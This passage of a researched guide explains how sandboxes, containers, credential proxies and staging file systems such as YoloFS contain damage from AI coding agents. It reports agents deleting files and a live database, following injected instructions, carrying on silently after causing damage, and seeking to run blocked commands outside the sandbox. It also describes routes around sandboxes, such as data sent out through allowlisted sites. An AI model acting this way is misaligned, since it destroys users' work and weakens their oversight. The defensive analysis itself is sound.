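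The best prompt took twice as long to answer as the short one, or nearly half an hour a day for someone who answers 50. The participants also had reason to be suspicious, since half the requests were unsafe. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe, people who behaved the same way would refuse about 140 harmless requests and still approve the unsafe one a quarter of the time. They would probably stop reading closely long before they had answered 1,000. A better prompt helps most when there are few prompts, and one way to reduce the number is to let the agent run freely inside a sandbox, as the next section explains.

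### The automatic reviewer becomes the default

When Anthropic released auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026, Claude Code still asked by default before every shell command and file change. Anthropic made auto mode available to all users on 10 July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on most paid plans, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026) for the technology site 9to5Mac. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow a week later.

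Its current documentation lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, on every plan. Exceptions include organisations that use its settings for American health-privacy law. Users who had saved a different default keep it unless they agree to change, and anyone can switch back to Manual mode.

The change does fix one problem with "always allow". In auto mode, Claude Code ignores allow rules as broad as "every Python command", which would otherwise let those commands skip the reviewer. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

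Anthropic's documentation says auto mode "reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety", and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is hard to reconcile with the company's own study, in which even fresh testers stopped only about one dangerous command in six. The advice makes more sense for an engineer who knows the system and sees one such prompt a day.

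The user also knows some things that no reviewer can, such as whether a folder of old photographs is clutter or the only copy. A model has to guess this from file names and whatever the user has typed.

### Plans and finished work

People seem better able to judge an agent's plan and its results than the commands it runs in between. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of those about how to do it. The traveller doesn't need to know Python to see that "read the three receipts, add up the fares, change nothing" is a sensible plan, or that "reorganise the home folder" is not what they asked for.

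However, approving a plan doesn't hold the agent to it. In Claude Code, approval switches the session to the permission mode the user picks, which determines which later actions need approval. If the agent departs from the plan, the user has to notice.

A plan can also be persuasive. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to work on a data set with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At four points there were two defensible options, and a coin flip had decided which one the agent would favour. The analysts, who didn't know this, went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

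Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake here. Choosing a statistical method is also harder than noticing that a plan includes deleting files. But these were experts in their own field, and a user reading an agent's plan for an unfamiliar job will probably accept most of what it proposes, so it helps to write down beforehand what the agent must not touch.

Programmers usually check an agent's finished changes by reviewing a diff, which shows exactly which lines the agent added or removed. In the survey of 203 developers, Wu and colleagues found that those who inspected diffs were less likely to approve without scrutiny an agent's requests to read sensitive files or run destructive commands. But 55% of respondents found large changes difficult to review, and 69% agreed that reading line by line couldn't keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

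The traveller can check the finished work by comparing the total of 260.25 euros with the three receipts, which takes a minute and would catch a misread fare. But as with the tampered receipt, a correct total wouldn't show what else the agent had opened. And if the agent has deleted the receipts, the traveller will find out too late to check the total against them.

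## How do sandboxes and containers confine a model's commands?

A sandbox could protect the traveller's receipts even if nobody noticed a bad command in time. It limits what a command can reach while it runs, whereas a permission prompt only controls whether the command may start. The same limits apply to every program that the command starts.

A sandbox can confine a program because programs depend on the kernel for almost everything outside their own memory. To open a file or a network connection, a program sends the kernel a request known as a system call. The kernel normally allows whatever the user's account may do, and a sandbox adds narrower rules for particular programs.

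If a sandbox allowed access only to the receipts folder, the script that mistakenly searched the whole home folder would fail to open files anywhere else, however many prompts the user had clicked through that day. The sandbox would block those files whether the model had made a mistake or followed an injected instruction.

Agents can combine a sandbox with an approval policy. In Codex, according to OpenAI's sandbox guide, commands run freely within the sandbox's limits, and a separate approval policy sets when the agent has to ask before going beyond them.

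### A separate account for the agent

One simple method is to give the agent its own user account. Desktop systems already stop people who share a computer from opening each other's private files, and the same restriction then applies to the agent.

Hazmat, an open-source tool, confines Claude Code, Codex, Cursor's agent and several others. According to Help Net Security's *Hazmat*, the tool gives the agent its own home folder and shares only the project folder the user selects. Before a session starts, one command prints where the agent can write, what it can only read, whether it can use the network, and whether a backup runs first. On a Mac, Hazmat then backs up the project, builds a sandbox policy for that session, switches to the agent's account and starts the harness, with a firewall rule already in force.

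Users can test the boundary in about a minute with a demonstration script. The script runs a command that tries to write a file into a throwaway project and read a private key in the user's real home folder. The command creates the file but can't read the key.

Hazmat's developers call its design verified because they described it in TLA+, a language for specifying how a system should behave in a form that a computer can check. Help Net Security points out that the program people install is separate from that description and has its own bugs.

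Both accounts still use the same kernel and the same installed programs. The agent can also read any file whose permissions let everyone on the computer read it, so the user has to trust the kernel and the permissions on each file.

### Rules for a single program

Operating systems can also restrict a single program and any others it starts, while still letting an agent use the software and settings already on the machine. Codex, Claude Code and Cursor all take this approach, though the mechanism differs from one operating system to another.

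On a Mac, Cursor uses Seatbelt, which runs a command under a profile that sets what the command may do, down to single files and folders. Haugland (2026) explains this choice in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*. Apple's newer App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run. Containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016, which means it discourages new uses, but Chrome still relies on it.

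On Linux, developers build a sandbox by combining several parts. Landlock limits which files a program can read or write, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls. Cursor uses both. Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap, which lets the program see only the folders that the harness has selected, some of them read-only.

OpenAI built its own sandbox for Codex on Windows because Windows had nothing suitable for a coding agent, according to Wiesen in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. AppContainer, the built-in Windows sandbox for apps, suits programs whose needs are known in advance. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, doesn't contain the user's tools and isn't included in Windows Home.

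OpenAI used Windows tokens, which record a running program's identity and rights, to limit which files a command can change. It created an extra identity that belongs to no person and gave it write access to the workspace. Each command runs with a write-restricted token, so it can change a file only if the user's account has permission and so does at least one identity on a short list that includes the new one. If a command tries to delete the user's family photographs, the deletion fails even if the account has permission, because no identity on the list does.

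OpenAI took two attempts to limit network access. The first prototype changed environment variables, settings that programs read when they start, to send network traffic to a dead address. Many ordinary tools followed the settings, but a program could ignore them and open a connection directly. Wiesen calls this protection advisory and notes that even well-meant software would sometimes bypass it.

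The current version of Codex on Windows runs commands under one of two new Windows accounts, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from the account meant for offline work. Codex needs a separate account so that the firewall can distinguish the agent's commands from the user's own, whereas Hazmat uses one to hide the user's files. Windows normally hides each user's home folder from other accounts, so OpenAI had to give the new accounts permission to read it.

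This set-up requires administrator rights once. According to its Windows documentation, OpenAI keeps the earlier type as a fallback, which presumably has weaker control of the network.

Under all of these rules, the command still runs on the host's kernel and can use every file the rules allow. The user has to trust the kernel and the people who wrote the rules.

### What Sandlock adds, and what it costs

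Sandlock, which Wang and Zheng propose for splitting a job into stages, combines Landlock and seccomp on Linux without needing administrator rights. The kernel enforces some rules directly, such as which folders a script may read, because the harness can set them before the script starts. Other rules depend on what the script does as it runs, such as which network address it tries to reach. In that case, the kernel pauses the script and refers the request to a supervisor, a small program outside the sandbox. If the address is on the allowlist, the supervisor makes the connection itself, using its own copy of the address so that the script can't switch to another one after the check.

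Sandlock can also hold back a script's changes to files until the script finishes, and the user can then keep or discard them. In the accident with the missing `trip` folder, the traveller could have seen that only one receipt was left and discarded the changes.

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on one Linux computer with a six-core processor. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the time a trivial command took. The same command took roughly a quarter of a second in a new container started with Docker, a widely used container program, or about 44 times as long as in Sandlock. At those speeds, 50 short commands would take about 13 seconds if each ran in a new container, compared with 0.3 seconds in Sandlock. But a harness can run all 50 commands in one container, so the difference is smaller in practice.

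The database Redis ran at practically full speed in Sandlock and at about 76% of full speed in Docker. Sandlock slowed the round trip for small network messages that the supervisor had to handle from 20 to 55 microseconds. Few users would notice, since a call to a model takes at least a tenth of a second.

The researchers also ran ten checks of whether the limits held, such as trying to read outside the permitted folders or connect to an address that wasn't on the allowlist. Sandlock passed all ten. The researchers call their evaluation preliminary, and the checks confirm only that the rules work in cases the developers chose, so they don't show how Sandlock would hold up against someone trying to break out.

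### Containers and virtual machines

A Linux container relies on two kernel features. Namespaces determine what a program can see, giving it its own folder tree, process list and network connections. Control groups determine how much memory and processor time it can use. A faulty script inside a container can't find the user's home folder unless the user has mounted it (made it available inside the container). If the user has set a memory limit, the script can't use up the laptop's memory either.

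Wang and Zheng concede that control groups are stronger than Sandlock's own limits on memory when code is deliberately trying to exhaust the machine.

All containers on a computer share its kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can weaken the isolation of all of them. Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* cites recent kernel vulnerabilities as a sign that containers don't isolate agents well enough. On a Mac or Windows computer, container software normally runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine, so they share that machine's Linux kernel rather than the computer's own.

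Google's gVisor is an ordinary program that runs between the container and the host's kernel. It receives the container's system calls and handles many of them itself, as a kernel would, so fewer kinds of request reach the host's kernel. This improves isolation, according to Wang and Zheng, but it slows some software down and doesn't work with every program. The user has to trust gVisor and the smaller part of the host's kernel that it relies on.

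A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who took control of that kernel would still be inside the virtual machine. To reach the host, they would also need to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, or in one of its simulated devices. Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation available for Claude Code, and Wang and Zheng recommend microVMs over their own tool for services that run hostile code from many customers.

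MicroVMs drop some features of a full virtual machine and start within hundreds of milliseconds, according to Fedora Magazine. Its guide shows how to run Claude Code in one with Podman, a container program, using almost the same commands as for an ordinary container. Users have to assign more memory and processor power than the default, or the system may shut programs down. Docker Sandboxes, a free product from Docker, also runs an agent in a microVM.

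An agent can run outside the sandbox that confines its commands. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents tools that let the agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi send every command to a Linux sandbox, which can access only the folders and network hosts the user has allowed. All three versions of the tools are prototypes. One uses WebAssembly, a format for running programs in a confined space, another uses Apple's container software, and the third simulates a computer with the program QEMU.

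The table puts the mechanisms roughly in order of separation.

| Mechanism | What it shares with the host | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Kernel, installed programs, files open to all accounts | Kernel, permissions on each file |
| Operating-system rules | Kernel, every file the rules leave open | Kernel, the rules |
| Container | Kernel, mounted folders | Kernel, container software |
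| gVisor | Part of the kernel's functions, mounted folders | gVisor, the part of the kernel it uses |
| MicroVM or full virtual machine | Hardware, mounted folders | Hypervisor and its simulated devices |

The order can mislead because it doesn't account for which folders the user shares. If a virtual machine has the whole home folder mounted and writable, an agent inside it can still delete the photographs in that folder. A simple set of operating-system rules that opens only one folder would protect them better.

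### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network. A script that can read saved passwords and reach any address can send the passwords to an attacker. Blocking the network prevents this, but a script that can write anywhere could get around the block by changing a file that another program loads when it starts. That program would then act on the change with the user's full rights, including normal network access.

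Limits on which files a script can read matter even when the sandbox has no network access, because the harness still passes whatever the script prints to the model, which may run on a provider's servers.

Many tasks need some network access, for example to download a software library. A proxy, a program that passes on network requests, can allow these requests and refuse others. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each address against a list of approved addresses, and an address that isn't on the list triggers a permission prompt. The operating system must also block direct connections, or a program could bypass the proxy, as it could in OpenAI's first Windows sandbox prototype.

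OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar network policy for the company's own staff. The policy allows access to expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

An allowlist is only as safe as the sites on it. If the list includes GitHub, a script can fetch a library from there but may also be able to upload a file. Claude Code's built-in proxy allows or blocks connections by site name and doesn't look inside encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish a download from an upload. Sandlock can also filter by request type and by part of a site, but for encrypted traffic the sandboxed program must first accept a certificate that lets Sandlock read the traffic.

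### Keeping keys out of the sandbox

To let an agent save its changes to a project on GitHub, users commonly put a GitHub token in a file or an environment variable inside the sandbox. The agent can then read the token, and a successful prompt injection might make the agent reveal it to someone else.

A credential proxy keeps the token outside the sandbox and adds it to the agent's requests before passing them to GitHub. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) shows how to do this in about ten lines of code on a service that Cloudflare sells. Cloudflare also considers giving the agent a token that expires quickly, so that a thief has little time to use it, but many services don't support the standard way of issuing such tokens.

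Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code uses a stricter proxy for Git, the program that records changes to a project. Inside the sandbox, Git has only a limited credential, which identifies it to the proxy. The proxy checks this credential and the request, including whether the agent is sending changes only to the branch (a separate line of work) that the user has set. It then attaches the real token to the request.

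The proxy has to check the request because an agent can misuse a key it can't see. With a credential proxy for the railway's website, the agent could fetch a missing receipt without learning the traveller's password. It could also cancel a booking, unless the proxy accepted only requests to download receipts.

### What Codex and Claude Code allow by default

Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default. Claude Code does so only after the user turns the sandbox on with `/sandbox`. The limits in the table apply to shell commands and the programs they start.

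| | Codex | Claude Code, sandbox off (default) | Claude Code, sandbox on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can write | Workspace, except some settings folders | Anything the user can change | Folder in which the agent started |
| Can read | Nearly anything the user can read | Anything the user can read | The whole computer, except denied folders |
| Can reach | No network | Any address | Approved domains |

With the sandbox off, Claude Code's permission rules and its automatic reviewer still determine whether a command starts.

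Both companies give sandboxed commands broad read access. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that programming tools depend on libraries and settings stored all over the machine, so limiting their reads to the workspace would break much ordinary work. OpenAI acknowledges that this access leaves sensitive files readable, including settings files that contain keys.

If a sandbox lets commands read private files, switching off the network reduces the risk, since a command that reads a key can't upload it. This also blocks legitimate downloads, so the user has to grant more access for those. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists the network as off by default.

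OpenAI chose operating-system rules over a container because many programmers have adapted their laptops to their work over time. Reproducing that environment in a container takes effort, and some tasks need tools that run only on the host.

These reasons make sense for programmers, but they hardly apply to the traveller. A script that adds three fares needs Python and the three receipts, not the rest of the home folder. Both products let users block reads of chosen folders, but the traveller would have to know that those folders can be read by default.

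In the Trajectory Labs test, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access. In OpenAI's guide, "full access" means that Codex runs without its sandbox and without asking for approval. The test therefore doesn't show how often attacks would succeed under Codex's default settings, although the sandbox might not have stopped attacks that worked through the browser connection.

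Claude Code's sandbox does not confine Claude's file tools, MCP servers or hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set points), according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. A malicious MCP server would therefore keep the user's full rights even with the sandbox on. Anthropic also publishes the sandbox as a separate program, which can enclose a single MCP server or a whole session. In bypass mode, Anthropic advises users to always enclose the whole session in this program, a container or a virtual machine.

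If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it stop instead.

### Fewer prompts

A sandbox can reduce approval fatigue as well as damage, because the agent can run commands within the limits without asking about each one. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. It didn't say how many users or sessions it counted or how it made the comparison. Its staff may also do different work from most customers.

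Cursor reports a smaller effect: its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two figures may not be comparable, since an agent can stop for reasons other than a permission prompt. Neither company reports how often its sandbox prevented harm.

Someone who answers 50 prompts a day would have only eight to answer if the 84% reduction held for them. Answering those would take less than five minutes a day, even with the most effective prompt from Hossain and colleagues' experiment. They would also deserve more attention, since most would concern something outside the sandbox.

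Today's Claude Code users may see a smaller drop in prompts. In auto mode, which wasn't available when Anthropic published the figure, the automatic reviewer already replaces most prompts. In Manual mode, turning on the sandbox removes prompts only if the user also chooses the option that approves sandboxed commands automatically.

The agent also needs information about the sandbox's limits. Haugland reports that Cursor's agents at first kept retrying commands the sandbox had blocked. Cursor then changed the harness so that the tool result stated which limit had blocked the command and, in some cases, suggested asking the user for more access. After the change, the agents recovered much better from blocked commands, and their scores on Cursor's internal benchmark improved significantly.

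### The three receipts in a sandbox

Suppose the traveller creates a folder called `trip` in their home folder, with the receipts in a subfolder called `receipts` and an empty subfolder called `output`. The agent should be able to read the receipts and write only to `output`, and its scripts should have no network access.

For Claude Code, these settings come close. They go in the user's own settings file, `~/.claude/settings.json`, where `~` stands for the home folder.

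```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["~/trip/receipts", "~/trip/output"]
    }
  },
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Edit(~/trip/receipts/**)"]
  }
}
```

The traveller then starts Claude Code in `output`, which makes `output` the folder where commands can write. The `denyRead` line stops commands from reading the home folder, and `allowRead` lets them read the two folders they need. Python is usually installed outside the home folder, so it still works.

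The `Edit` rule stops Claude's file-editing tool, which runs outside the sandbox, from changing a receipt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` prevents Claude from asking to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, which a tired user might approve.

The settings list no permitted domains, so if a script tries to connect to any domain, the traveller will see a prompt and can refuse. The settings also apply to every later session until the traveller changes them, which could be confusing when the next job involves a different folder. The settings file is outside `output`, so a sandboxed script can't change its own limits.

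A container can enforce nearly the same limits for one script. If the agent has written a script called `total.py` in `output`, this command runs it in Docker on a Mac or a Linux machine:

```
docker run --rm --network none \
  -v "$HOME/trip/receipts:/receipts:ro" \
  -v "$HOME/trip/output:/output" \
  python:3 python3 /output/total.py
```

The lines that start with `-v` mount the two folders, and `ro` makes the receipts read-only. If Docker doesn't already have a copy of Python, it downloads one before the container starts, so the script needs no network access.

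In either arrangement, the script can read the three fares and save the total of 260.25 euros. An attempt to delete a receipt fails. If the tampered receipt led the model to search the home folder for saved passwords, the command wouldn't find them. But the script could still add the wrong numbers or overwrite an earlier total in `output`.

### How the model stays within reach

The script has no network access, but it doesn't need to contact the model, which normally runs on the provider's servers. The harness contacts the model, and in these examples the harness runs outside the sandbox.

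When the user runs the whole harness inside a sandbox, as Anthropic advises for bypass mode, the sandbox has to allow connections to the model's provider so that the harness can send the traveller's question to the model. For Claude Code, Anthropic tells users to allow `api.anthropic.com`, plus two more addresses if they sign in with an account instead of an API key.

None of these arrangements changes what the harness sends to the provider, so the text of the receipts still leaves the laptop when Claude reads them.

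## What does a sandbox leave exposed, and what else limits the damage?

The traveller's sandboxed script could still overwrite an earlier total in `output`, because permission to save files there also lets it change them. Any sandbox that lets an agent do useful work leaves risks like this. Other measures protect against many of them, but have drawbacks.

### Files the agent may change

The usual protection for files inside the workspace is the ability to restore an earlier version. Programmers mostly use version control for this, which is software that records successive states of a project. In Git, the user saves the current state as a commit and can later restore any file from it. If an agent empties a source file, one command brings back the last committed version.

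Git records only the files the user has added to the project, and programmers often tell it to ignore large files and files that hold passwords. Work done since the last commit isn't in the record either. Git keeps its record in an ordinary folder, `.git`, which a command with full write access to the project can delete. If that happens, the user can restore the record from a second copy on another machine.

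Some file systems, such as ZFS and Btrfs, can take snapshots, which preserve the state of a disk or folder at one moment. A snapshot includes the files that Git ignores, but restoring it may also discard unrelated work the user has done since.

A third method is staging, in which software keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. Sandlock can do this for a single script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* extends staging to whole agent sessions, and begins with a study of what goes wrong without staging.

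### What 290 damage reports have in common

The researchers, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft Research and Iowa State University, collected 290 public reports about 13 harnesses from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these reports, 205 come from GitHub pages where users report problems. Across the full set, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing any damage.

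Of the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, 44% involved overwritten or altered files, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. In 42%, the harm extended beyond the project to system files, the user's other files or credentials. The rest apparently stayed inside the project, where a sandbox that allows writing there gives no protection.

Where the outcome was known, 40% of users permanently lost some or all of the material, 31% recovered it easily, and 29% recovered it with a lot of work. The agent carried on as though nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known.

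Like the earlier stories of wiped drives, these reports can't show how common damage is. People are more likely to write about a loss they couldn't repair, so 40% probably overstates the share of losses that are permanent. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, but the difference may only reflect how many people use each tool and where they complain.

Each report can involve several causes. The model chose a wrong action in 130 reports, failed to follow the user's instructions in 56 and followed injected instructions in 21. Accidents therefore greatly outnumber attacks in this collection, although a successful theft is also less likely to be noticed and reported. In 28 of the 56 reports of unfollowed instructions, the harness had dropped the instruction (such as "don't touch this folder") from the model's context when it shortened a long conversation to make room. A better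 model wouldn't have helped in those cases, because it wouldn't have seen the instruction either.

Sandboxes contributed to 41 reports. Some blocked legitimate work, such as running a project's tests, until users switched them off. Others worked properly, but the agent damaged files it had permission to change.

### Holding changes back until the user accepts them

The researchers then built YoloFS, a file system for Linux. (Programmers call bypass mode "YOLO mode", from "you only live once".) It runs between the agent's commands and the real files. When a command creates, alters, renames or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change and leaves the real files alone.

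It does this with a store, a map and a journal. The store holds the contents of new and altered files, the map gives the current location of each file's contents, and the journal lists every change to the map in order. The agent's commands work as if the changes had really happened. At the end, the user gets a list of files added, altered, renamed or deleted, and can accept or discard the changes. The agent can't accept its own changes.

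Take the earlier accident, in which the folder `trip` didn't exist and three `mv` commands left only the third receipt. Under YoloFS, the map would now contain

```
trip           ->  contents of the original receipt-3.txt
receipt-1.txt  ->  nothing
receipt-2.txt  ->  nothing
receipt-3.txt  ->  nothing
```

The agent's next command would show one file called `trip` and no receipts. But all three receipts would still be on the disk, and they would reappear as soon as the traveller discarded the session.

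The agent could also catch the mistake itself. By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a summary of what changed. `mv` prints nothing when it succeeds, but the summary would list `receipt-1.txt` as renamed to `trip`, and the agent could undo the rename before it lost track of the second receipt.

Taking a snapshot is little work because it only adds a marker to the journal. To go back, YoloFS rebuilds the map by replaying the journal's changes up to that marker. If a command changes a staged file after a snapshot, YoloFS puts the new contents in a fresh copy and keeps the old one. The journal also keeps the abandoned steps, so the user can inspect them later and the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake.

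None of this protects a secret that a script has already read. YoloFS therefore lets the user set a rule for any file or folder: allow everything, allow reading only, ask before writing, ask before any access, or refuse access. A folder without its own rule takes the rule of the folder that contains it. When a script tries to open a file marked "ask", YoloFS pauses the script and shows the user the file's path, the operation and the program's name. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses access.

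The user can make an answer about a folder permanent, which is safer than choosing "always allow" for a Python command. A permanent rule for `~/trip` covers only that folder, whichever command opens it.

### Eleven commands with hidden damage

To test YoloFS, the researchers prepared 11 small projects in which a routine command also did something destructive. In one, a code formatter also deleted the documentation. In some projects the agent could have found the problem by reading a short script, while in others the problem was inside a compiled program. The researchers ran Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS, and ran three other agents for comparison. A program answered permission prompts in place of the user, following fixed rules.

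| Agent | Agent undid the damage | Agent accepted it, but changes stayed staged | Agent asked the user | Real files damaged | Command didn't run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The model detected most destructive changes once it had a list of affected files, even though the researchers had not told it to look for such changes. This suggests that the earlier failures came largely from missing information.

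The Codex result is less reassuring than it looks. When each command ran into a sandbox restriction, Codex requested the user's approval to run it again outside the sandbox. The request showed the command but not its hidden effect, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

In the three cases that Claude accepted, the damage looked like part of the job. For example, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. Claude noted the deletion but treated it as normal. YoloFS protects the real files only until the user reviews the changes. The researchers didn't test whether people would reject such changes, and a user who has just read the agent's explanation may well accept them.

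The figure of eight is also imprecise because there were only 11 tasks. If they are treated as a random sample, the result is compatible with a true rate of about 39% to 94%. The projects contained between 10 and 41 lines of code, and a missing file is easier to notice in a project that small than in one with thousands of lines.

The second test covered 112 routine jobs, such as copying a file or searching a folder, some of them outside the project. Claude Code completed 99% of these with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, a user would have had to respond an average of 0.4 times per job, down from 0.9. Codex also averaged 0.4 and completed every job, so an ordinary sandbox can reduce interruptions just as much. The researchers told all the agents to use shell commands, which may have made Claude Code ask more often than it normally does.

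YoloFS hardly slows the computer down. It read and wrote a large file at speeds within 2% of those of Ext4, a standard Linux file system. In a realistic work session on the Linux kernel, the only noticeable delay was 3.5 seconds at the end, when YoloFS saved more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS, an existing Linux system that can also stage changes, took 18% longer than YoloFS. OverlayFS has to copy a whole file to rename it, and in a separate test it stopped working at around 50 snapshots because each one added a layer.

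YoloFS covers only files. If an agent sends an email or cancels a booking, no file system can undo that. YoloFS also runs only on Linux, so a traveller with a Mac would need a cruder method, such as letting the agent work on a copy of the folder.

### Files that run after the session

An agent can also change a file that will later run outside the sandbox. OpenAI gives the example of Prettier, a program that tidies the layout of code. A project often contains its own copy of Prettier, in a folder the agent can write to, and many editors run it whenever the user saves a file. If the agent has put malicious code into that copy, the editor runs the code at the next save, outside the sandbox and with the user's full rights. The change may not show up in Git, because programmers usually set Git to ignore the folder where such packages are stored.

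The traveller has a simpler version of the same problem. The agent saved a script called `total.py` in `output` and ran it in a container without network access. If the traveller double-clicks the script next month to add up new receipts, it may run without the container's limits.

Configuration files need special protection because other programs act on them automatically. An agent's own settings can list hooks and MCP servers, which often run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the chip company's in-house security testers, recommends that only the user edit such files, by hand, and that agents be blocked from changing them even with the user's approval. A harmful hook saved in a shared project can also affect everyone who downloads the project.

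Codex partly follows this approach. By default, it makes `.codex` and `.git` read-only, even inside the workspace. `.codex` holds Codex's settings, and `.git` can hold scripts that Git runs at certain points, such as before each commit.

This doesn't solve the Prettier problem, because Prettier is an ordinary package and agents often have good reason to install or update packages. A cautious programmer could delete the installed packages after the session and download them again from a trusted source. NVIDIA also recommends running the entire code editor inside the sandbox, so that anything the editor starts has the same limits. With YoloFS, the altered package would appear in the final review, though perhaps as one line among thousands. OpenAI treats the model's training as the other layer of defence, which means relying on the model not to write the malicious code.

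### Secrets that leave by an approved route

A script may be able to send data out through a site on the allowlist, as the GitHub example in the previous section showed. InfoQ (2026) points out that an agent makes this familiar weakness worse because it can look for unintended ways through a service, while a normal program only does what its programmer wrote.

Convenient allowlists tend to be long. GitLab, a company that hosts programming projects, runs agents in automated jobs called flows. By default, a flow can reach little more than the job's own machine and GitLab's services, according to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*. An optional setting adds a recommended list of more than 100 domains for downloading software. The list includes GitHub, Google's cloud storage and every address under Amazon's storage service, where any customer can rent space. GitLab warns that these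 domains could be used to send data out.

A user can limit a sandbox's web access by time as well as by destination. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a sandbox that can reach two sites, GitHub and a package library, while it installs software, then loses all web access before the rest of the work begins. The agent can't use GitHub to send out anything it reads afterwards. The installation still runs with a connection, though, so private files should stay out of the sandbox until it has finished.

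OpenAI's network policy for its own staff (OpenAI, 2026) automatically allows the company's own sites and a Microsoft login page, and blocks Pastebin, where anyone can post text. Web searches return OpenAI's stored copies of pages instead of contacting the live sites. Employees can't override administrators' rules, and logs record which connections the proxy allowed or refused.

These measures leave a script fewer ways to send data out. Another protection is to keep secrets where the script can't read them. Credential proxies, described in the previous section, keep keys out of the sandbox entirely. OpenAI's policy stores the login details for Codex and its MCP servers in the operating system's protected password store instead of a plain file. For the traveller, the `denyRead` line provides most of this protection.

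### Credentials that work beyond the laptop

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database. The agent ran on Replit's machines, isolated from Lemkin's own computer, which was never at risk. But the agent had working access to the database, and anyone with that access could have deleted it. By Lemkin's account, the database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

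A tighter sandbox would have made no difference unless it had also cut off the agent's access to the database. A credential proxy that simply attached the password to every request would not have helped either. Lemkin needed a credential with fewer permissions. If the agent had been able to change only a test copy of the database, the same command would have destroyed nothing of value. Replit promised to separate live and development databases, which would achieve this. It also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

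Developers can also limit how long a credential works by using the quickly expiring tokens mentioned in the previous section. In the version Cloudflare describes, the sandbox receives a token that proves only which job it is running. It exchanges this for an access token that expires very soon, and the developer can cancel the first token when the job ends.

Making an access token expire early limits the damage if it is stolen, but does little against accidents, because an agent can delete a database in seconds while its token is still valid. Preventing that requires limiting what the token permits, for example by allowing the agent to read records but not delete them.

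Many business services offer limited credentials of this kind, but a consumer website often has just one login that covers everything. The traveller can't give the agent a railway password that lets it download receipts but not cancel tickets. The practical substitute is to download the receipts by hand and keep the agent away from the logged-in browser.

### Sandboxes that aren't running

A sandbox can fail to start without interrupting the work. GitLab's flows run inside Anthropic's sandbox software, which must be installed in the container that runs the job and needs certain permissions from the operating system. If the software or the permissions are missing, the flow by default runs anyway, with access to any network address the machine can reach. GitLab warns that a flow can "run fine and still be unprotected". The only sign is a warning in the job's log, which few people are likely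 to open when the job has succeeded.

Since version 19.6, an administrator or the owner of a top-level group of projects can tick "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". Jobs then fail instead of running without protection, and individual projects can't turn the requirement off. Claude Code's `failIfUnavailable` setting does the same for a single user.

GitLab documents a gap in its sandbox requirement. The job checks for a command called `srt`, the name of the sandbox program. A project that supplies its own container or set-up script can give that name to a different program, so passing the check doesn't guarantee isolation. For jobs that might run without the sandbox, GitLab suggests a firewall on the machine itself.

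The set-up script also runs before the sandbox starts and, according to GitLab, can read all the job's variables, including the access token of whoever triggered the flow. Anyone who can edit the script can influence what runs on behalf of other users, so GitLab recommends that a security reviewer approve every change to it.

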